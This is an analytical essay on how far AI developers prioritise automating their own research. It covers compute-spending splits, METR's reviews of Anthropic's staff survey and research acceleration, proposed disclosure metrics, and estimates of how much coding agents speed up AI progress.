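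Epoch AI then estimated how much of this went to the final training runs of released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives roughly $400 million. The final runs cost about $500 million in total. This leaves about $4.5 billion, or two-thirds of OpenAI's computing budget, for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

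Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably made up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

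OpenAI then seems to have changed its priorities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company split its computing power about equally between research and serving customers in 2025.

For Anthropic, the best source is the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used it to estimate how the company divided its computing spending in the first half of the year. Of the $8.95 billion total, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free users. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

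The table compares these figures with the split Dean assumed for the leading company in *AI 2027*'s compute forecast. Dean's figures for "everything else" include 2% for monitoring AI systems.

| Company and period | Serving customers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's assumption, 2024 | 33% | 67% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | about 74% |
| Dean's assumption, 2025 | 30% | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
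| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 49% | at least 51% |
| Dean's assumption, 2026 | 28% | 72% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 34% | at least 66% |

Dean expected the share of compute used for customers to fall slowly. At OpenAI it roughly doubled in 2025, so the forecast was badly wrong about the company Dean had based it on. Anthropic's 2026 figure is close to Dean's forecast, though its 2025 figure was far off. Dean was more accurate about total compute, assuming that the leading company would average the equivalent of a million H100s in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million during that year.

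The way Anthropic divides its computing power is fairly strong evidence that it values research highly. The prospectus describes customer demand as greater than the available computing power, so the company was giving up sales to keep its research going. But serving each request also takes less computing power than it used to, which lowers serving's share without any change of priorities. And a company that cares only about products still needs research to build the next one. A forecaster trying to separate "products first" from "research automation first" would want to know how much computing power goes to AI agents doing research. Dean assumed 4% for 2026, but the estimate from Anthropic's accounts doesn't separate this use from training.

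Estimates of the computing used for experiments are even harder to compare. Dean's best guess for 2024 assigns 40% of computing to training runs, 20% to artificial data and only 4% to experiments. The 40% looks too high for final runs alone. Dean justifies it with a four-month pretraining run and two and a half months of RL, each on 100,000 chips, but these would use only about 22% of the year's computing. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of released models used about 7%.

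This matters because *AI 2027*'s fast progress depends partly on moving chips to experiments, whose share rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027. The public figures are consistent with OpenAI already using a third of its chips for experiments in 2024, which would rule out a similar ninefold increase. They are also consistent with most of the unexplained $4.5 billion having gone to artificial data and large unreleased models, in which case such an increase would still be possible.

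### Where the spending figures come from

Many estimates rest on documents that companies wrote for another purpose. OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from papers it showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last three months of the year. The estimate of Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in looking larger. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and its own at 1.9.

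Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers checked the memo. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity measured by power, but its reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year, which would explain this gap. Epoch AI also estimated how many Amazon chips were running at a campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, and the estimate was consistent with the memo. Epoch AI kept the memo's figure but gave it a wide margin of error.

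Securities filings are more reliable, because a company that misleads investors about its finances can face lawsuits and penalties. But they appear late and give little detail. Anthropic's prospectus, which is 335 pages long according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), appeared about four months after the end of the period it covered. Sacra reports that Anthropic then spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, but doesn't break down the total by use. About $5 billion went to short-term capacity at higher prices, so Anthropic's spending grew faster than its supply of chips.

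A prospectus also describes a company's aims. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A prospectus is better evidence than a speech, but companies use it to sell shares and to list anything that might go wrong, so Anthropic has two reasons to emphasise AI that improves itself.

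### What a survey of 16 employees can show

Staff know things that no budget shows, such as which tasks they no longer do themselves, and a company can survey them within days. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It relied mainly on a staff survey because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests for working independently.

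Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven chose the lowest option, "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. After Anthropic contacted the other five, four agreed with the lowest option and one never gave a direct answer. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

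METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this. The most serious was that someone who thought the chance was 2% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 sincere and well-informed answers could not show that the chance was low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

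METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, given its own experiments on how much AI helps programmers. Employees may be especially bad at guessing what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

METR rated the other problems as minor. Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk, which might have pressured them, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

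METR also considered the small sample a minor problem, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know what the whole staff thought. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had immediately answered "no", as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. With five initial doubters out of 16, the share of doubters among the whole staff could have been anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

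METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on the months people had used the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It also objected that the survey question didn't cover whether AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers.

### Access for outside evaluators

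METR could find these faults because Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. From these, METR learned that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which an outsider with only the published report could not have known.

METR had this access under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto it entirely. Anthropic did neither. It had also allowed METR to tell people that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if nothing was published. METR wants to remove the general veto in future. Redactions are still a problem, since Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's later assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

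The review was also slow. METR received the material in early March and published in May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, which the review did not cover.

### Metrics that companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and how that automation affects AI progress and human oversight. Six relate most directly to research strategy.

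| Metric | What a change might indicate | Another possible cause | Sensitivity for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of computing power | More AI agents doing research | Cheaper models or a change in customer demand | High |
| Computing as a share of research spending | AI doing work that staff used to do | Larger training runs or dearer chips | Moderate |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Fewer people needed | Funding or the job market | Moderate to high |
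| How researchers spend their time | More time checking AI's work | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in major decisions | More trust in AI's judgement | Staff misjudging or understating AI's role | High |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | AI becoming more useful | Novelty or rising expectations | Low |

Companies would lose little by publishing staff estimates, but these are among the least reliable figures. Outsiders would learn much more from how companies divide their computing power, but so would competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect this information confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Such totals would hide some of what forecasters want to know. If one company moved chips from research to serving customers while another moved the same number the other way, the totals would stay the same.

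Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues give a case in which this would be a serious problem. Suppose AI does almost all of a company's research, but progress is still limited by how quickly people can choose the direction. The metrics would show a great deal of automation with little acceleration. Once AI could choose the direction too, research might speed up enormously while the metrics hardly changed.

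### Why the same evidence leaves forecasters apart

The workshop Toner and colleagues describe took place in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected AI to automate research quickly and become far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

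People expecting slow AI progress and people expecting fast progress could each explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other group. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slow progress could see a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame poor software that developers would soon improve. When AI took over more research tasks, those expecting slow progress could reply that these were the easy ones, with clear instructions and checkable results. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

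Even forecasters who agree about a developer's strategy could disagree about when AI will reach the milestone. A sceptic might accept every weight in the invented example but think that automated research will soon meet tasks that AI can't do, and so give "research automation first" a 30% chance of reaching the milestone by 2030, rather than the optimist's 60%. If the developer then moves its chips to research, and both forecasters raise the weight of that strategy to 0.75, the gap between their forecasts widens, because the optimist's rises from 41% to about 50% and the sceptic's only from 26% to 28%.

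The most useful observations are those that the two groups would predict differently. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, then to directing research programmes. They also suggest checking whether people keep finding new kinds of research work that AI can't yet do. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or directing research, the two abilities that the groups disagree about most.

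## Do developers put automating AI research ahead of selling products?

The fast progress in *AI 2027* depends on a company using many AI agents for its own research, on computing power that could otherwise earn money from customers. In Dean's compute forecast, the leading company runs about 600,000 copies of its research AI by the end of 2027. The copies run on few of the company's chips but need many more for experiments and training data. The share of computing power used for all this internal work grows from 25% in 2024 to 63% at the end of 2027, while the share that serves customers falls from 33% to 13%.

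Dean expects the company to serve customers with the equivalent of about two million H100 chips in 2027, up from 75,000 in 2024, and to earn $140 billion that year. But if it kept the customers' share at 33%, it could serve them with about two and a half times as many chips at the end of 2027 as it does in this forecast. A real company would have to be willing to give up the extra sales.

### FutureSearch's objection and its first check

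In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) doubted that many companies would put automating AI research ahead of selling products. They work at FutureSearch, which contributed to AI 2027's forecasts. They pointed out that OpenAI, the most likely real counterpart of the scenario's fictional company OpenBrain, had said more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI. But the scenario requires only one leading company to put most of its resources into AI for its own use, so it could still come true if every other developer chose products.

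FutureSearch's forecasters expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did. Commercial priorities can explain only part of this difference. Schwarz and colleagues also expected research to be slow because some experiments take weeks or months. Of the listed gaps between benchmarks and real work, the one where FutureSearch's estimates differed most from the AI Futures Project's was a technical problem, working without ready-made tests.

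In October 2025, FutureSearch checked what five developers had done since the scenario came out.

| Developer | FutureSearch's verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Heavy focus on speeding up its own research with coding agents, including wide internal use of Claude Code |
| OpenAI | A strong move towards consumers, with the Sora video app and shopping features; built Codex, apparently to compete with Claude Code |
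| Google DeepMind | No change: still an emphasis on fundamental research and on tools for its programmers |
| xAI | Focused on the X social network and chatbot companions; its Grok 4 model was probably not speeding up its research at all |
| Meta | Focused on companions and advertising, and treated "superintelligence" as a set of consumer features |

FutureSearch called this "light" evidence for its original view, and that description seems right. Four of the five developers appeared to have other priorities, but Anthropic was doing roughly what the scenario described. The verdicts also relied mostly on visible products, and a company can launch a video app while running a large research programme that outsiders don't see. OpenAI announced its first dated goal for automating research that autumn.

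FutureSearch found some further light support in the other forecasters' revisions. Kokotajlo's median, for example, had moved from 2028 to 2029. But FutureSearch conceded that if rapid AI-driven progress did arrive in 2029 or 2032, as those forecasters then expected, they would have been closer to the truth than it was. Soon afterwards, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reasons were new time-horizon results and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. They did not cite any change in developers' priorities.

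### The same five developers in late 2026

OpenAI has public deadlines for automating research. In September 2026, it announced that it had met the first, which was for an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as an AI that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, including some work that would keep a skilled researcher busy for days. OpenAI judged this by its own measurements, and the definition doesn't include a success rate. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

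OpenAI kept its consumer business while pursuing automated AI research, so FutureSearch's verdict on the company was incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around one billion users, and serving them took about half of the company's computing power in 2025.

The evidence about Anthropic has become stronger. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports figures from the company's amended prospectus. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding shares, for the first time. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic told investors it expects the computing power it uses internally to keep accelerating its development.

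In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic had also officially forecast "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that AI fitting Anthropic's description could automate all or nearly all AI research. In late 2025, Redwood Research gave such AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, mainly because METR's trend pointed to a 16-hour time horizon only at the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached that horizon in April, which weakens this reason for doubt, although a 16-hour horizon is still far short of full automation. The forecast doesn't show that Anthropic planned to automate its research, but a company that expects automated research within two years has good reason to prepare for it.

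Google DeepMind has been more cautious in public. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark calls it the most circumspect of the three leading developers. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but he quotes DeepMind's position that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible". This is a narrower aim than automating all AI research, because alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend.

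Google has nonetheless moved computing power towards DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Dean had put the share at about 30% a year earlier and expected it to reach 90% by the end of 2027, so the shift is roughly on the path he predicted. Epoch AI's figure includes the chips that serve DeepMind's models to users, so it is only weak evidence about research automation.

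The other two developers still seem to have different priorities. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Meta became a huge customer of Anthropic, then began pushing its staff to use tools Meta had built. Meta may want to automate its own research, or it may just want to save money. The evidence is clearer for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Anthropic has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips. A developer that put automating its own research first would be unlikely to rent so many chips to a competitor, unless it had more than it could use.

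### Coding agents serve both aims

Developers can sell coding agents and also use them to automate research, whereas FutureSearch's objection assumes that these two goals compete. Kokotajlo reports that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

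Dean forecast that the leading company would earn $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic will earn about $50 billion that year if its fourth quarter only matches its third. FutureSearch had singled out Anthropic for its focus on automating research, but the company has also been a major commercial success, largely because programmers elsewhere wanted the same tools as its own researchers.

Clark explains that a commercial coding agent is so useful for AI research because the field advances only occasionally through a radical idea. Most of the time, people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, and fix it. In one Anthropic test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

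The overlap isn't complete. In another test, PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small models by training them further after pretraining. In spring 2026, the best agents achieved only about half the improvement that human researchers had. Companies can sell a very good coding agent long before it can do a researcher's whole job.

Revenue also helps pay for research. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. But Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion. Sales may therefore help research mainly by persuading investors and chip suppliers to commit to a much larger company.

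### Where the two aims still conflict

Automating AI research conflicts with selling products most clearly over scarce chips. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, internal use of Claude worth $100 million at customer prices costs about $15 million in computing. But Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so using those chips internally could mean giving up close to $100 million in sales. Automating research can therefore cost several times what appears in the accounts. The estimate is rough because some customers pay less than the list price and others might not have bought more.

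This conflict is easier to manage when a company is adding chips quickly, because it can favour research without cutting service to existing customers. Over the same period, the share of Anthropic's computing budget spent on paying customers fell sharply, but the amount more than doubled from a year earlier. Dean's forecast has the same pattern. If a company's supply of chips stopped growing, giving more of them to research would leave fewer for customers.

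Long contracts for computing power tie research to sales in another way. Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could put huge pressure on Anthropic's margins if demand slows. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, so if customers left, it would at first have spare chips that it still had to pay for and could use for research. Weak sales might therefore speed up research for a while, before a shortage of money slowed it down.

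Staff time is limited too, so an engineer who spends a month on a shopping feature can't spend it improving training methods. In the earlier calculation with the growth equation, moving half of all research effort to product work lengthened a ten-year wait to about 10.5 to 12 years, if software accounts for half of AI progress. Coding agents may reduce the staff time that products require by doing more of the work.

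A developer also has to choose what to train its models to do well. Training a companion chatbot to keep people chatting probably does little to help it find a fault in a training run. Even coding customers can have different needs from AI researchers, since many want ordinary business software, whereas AI research often needs unusual code. Karpathy found in 2025 that agents handled that kind of code badly.

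Making models cheaper to run helps both customers and researchers. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. The efficiency gain also lets the company run more research agents on the same chips.

A forecaster could therefore divide the "products first" row of the invented example into two. Suppose that developers have a 20% chance of putting coding products first and a 10% chance of putting consumer products first, and that the chances of the milestone by 2030 are 50% and 20% respectively. With the other rows unchanged, the total is

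0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 44%

instead of 41%. The gap between research automation and coding products is now only ten percentage points, so mistaking one for the other would hardly matter. Mistaking a consumer strategy for either would matter much more.

### Would a safety-minded leader slow down?

FutureSearch also concluded from its October 2025 check that if Anthropic was the only leading developer concentrating on faster internal research, a scenario like *AI 2027* was significantly less likely. It considered Anthropic the developer most concerned about safety, and thought the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of more capable models, made it likely to intervene or slow down at certain levels of risk. FutureSearch also thought Google was too large, slow and regulated to act as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

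This inference assumes that Anthropic is willing to slow down alone, and there is little sign of that. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause, while announcing that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful developer.

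The effect of one developer stopping alone also depends on its rivals' progress and priorities. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. If the leader stopped and its closest rival kept pursuing the same milestone at the same pace, the delay would be no longer than the leader's head start. The delay could be much longer if every rival was concentrating on consumer products. FutureSearch's inference was therefore more plausible in October 2025, when Anthropic seemed to be the only developer putting the automation of AI research first, than after OpenAI had set dates for automating its own research.

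A company's reputation for caution is also an imperfect guide to whether it will pause. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, its researchers moved much of the computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall in a week. A safety-minded leader should make a forecaster somewhat more confident of interruptions like these, but should add much less confidence in a lasting slowdown by one company.

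### What one developer's focus means for a forecast

Because one company is enough to reach a milestone, a forecaster shouldn't average developers' priorities. If each developer i has a probability pᵢ of putting research automation first, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five developers each have a 20% chance of putting research automation ahead of products, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 67%. Their decisions aren't independent, because all five face similar investors and customers. If they always made the same choice, the chance would be only 20%. But Anthropic has clearly chosen research automation, and the chance that at least one developer does so can't be lower than the chance that Anthropic does, whatever consumer products the others sell.

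The developer also needs enough resources to reach the milestone. Clark mentions two start-ups, Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil, that aim specifically to automate AI research. Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million, less than a fifth of what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX each month. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic had about 19% of the five large developers' combined computing power at the end of 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 48%. OpenAI's goals therefore matter more to a forecast than the arrival of several small companies that aim to automate AI research, even though OpenAI uses much of its computing power for customers.

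Developers also respond to each other's success. OpenAI apparently built Codex to compete with Claude Code, and daily use of Codex rose tenfold between early August 2026 and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares that autumn. If coding agents keep earning money and making research easier, other developers will have two reasons to invest in them. A forecaster who assumes that Meta's or Google's priorities won't change could miss this shift.

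## How much does automating AI research speed up progress?

A company that puts research automation first gives up some sales in return for faster progress. How much sooner it reaches a milestone depends on its AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI research progress.

The parts of research that AI can't speed up limit this factor. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's week, and that planning experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results take the other half. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the coding half shrinks to a twentieth of the old week:

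speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

If AI also doubled the speed of the other half of the researcher's work, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 3.3. Even instant coding would raise it only to 2, so modest help with the slow work is worth more than further gains in coding.

This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, but people usually want more code when it becomes easier to produce. A researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of one. The value of the extra four depends on how well additional code can substitute for the other inputs to research, which remain scarce.

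### What eight times as much code implies

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like left and right shoes, and substitutes if one can easily replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for inputs that only work in fixed proportions and above 1 for substitutes.

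Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added eight times as much code per day to its codebase as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon study, used this figure in a July 2026 note to estimate how much faster the company's researchers were working. METR published the note, but the assumptions and conclusion are Kwa's, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

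If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half their time, even instant coding could only have doubled their code output. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, unless most of the new code is padding. If σ is 1, the estimate is simple:

U = M^β

Here U is the researcher's speed-up, M is the growth in code output, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is about 2.8. Other values of σ give almost the same answer.

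| σ | Coding speed-up needed to explain the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers shift to the other work once coding is quick, so coding must have become very fast to produce that much code in less time. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of the week coding, so a smaller coding speed-up is enough. These two effects nearly cancel when output has grown about 7.4-fold, so the stability of Kwa's estimate is partly luck. The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 50% after asking around. The estimated speed-up would be 1.9 if β were 30%, and 4.3 if it were 70%.

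The quality of the extra code is also uncertain. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate is 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for that would lower the estimate to about 2. Some of the code is work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as an interactive diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

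Kwa settles on a speedup of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. A colleague, Nate Rush, gives more weight to the problems and suggests that real code output may have grown only about 2.5-fold, which would make researchers about 1.6 times as fast. A reader of Kwa's forum post said that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. If AI research is similar, the number of good ideas limits progress, and measuring code output will overstate the gain. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it made the rest of the work even 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

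### From faster researchers to better models

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute stayed the same, researchers working 2.5 times as fast would speed up research by a factor of about 1.7. They would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall rate of progress, even if its researchers were working more than twice as fast.

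Larger training runs also make models better, and faster research doesn't directly make those runs grow faster. If software supplies half of AI progress and speeds up in proportion to research, overall progress gets only half of the extra speed. This table therefore halves the extra speed given by Greenblatt's formula.

| Labour speed-up | Research speed-up, same compute | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
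| 1.8 (tenfold faster coding in the opening example) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

By this reasoning, coding agents that greatly changed how engineers work might make a company's models improve only 20% or 30% faster. METR's researchers expected little acceleration at Anthropic for similar reasons. They thought a clear change in the overall pace would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of growing compute.

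### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of a company's pace. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

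Zvi recounts that the team also saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, measures of algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

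METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

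The interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress was twice as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. That help then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

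This is well above the 1.3 implied by Kwa's estimate, and according to the table, it would require researchers to work nearly five times as fast. Several things could explain the gap. Anthropic had stronger models in October than in the spring, and they may have helped with more than code. Software may account for more than half of progress. Anthropic's compute for experiments may also have grown unusually quickly, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out. Or the index may overstate the acceleration.

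The staff's own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and one person's speed is different from a company's.

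METR had good reason to be cautious because, in its own early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer with it. METR (2026) later found signs that newer tools saved time, but couldn't determine how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

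Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR judged that AI working on its own could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that it soon might. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and found no sign of a significant one. It was not confident in this conclusion, which had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

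METR says the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. It could also be lower, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, its benchmarks are close to saturation, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

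Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that explaining what drives the speed-up could help others go faster too. Zvi infers that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

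The result also affects Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

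### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

When METR included models from all developers, progress since October 2025 was only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less suited to benchmarks than other companies' models.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't double in speed until late 2025, possibly because it got the same gain from large-scale RL a year later. Epoch AI's data fit the earlier part of this account. After the first reasoning models came out, the best scores on its index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. If each company got the same speed-up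 once, the industry's pace hasn't doubled twice.

Delayed gains from RL could well explain the change in late 2025, and METR also thinks that causes other than AI's help mattered then. Delayed RL gains explain autumn 2026 less well, because a one-off gain should fade, and METR saw signs that some growth rates were still rising. METR's researchers also had data on RL that nostalgebraist lacked.

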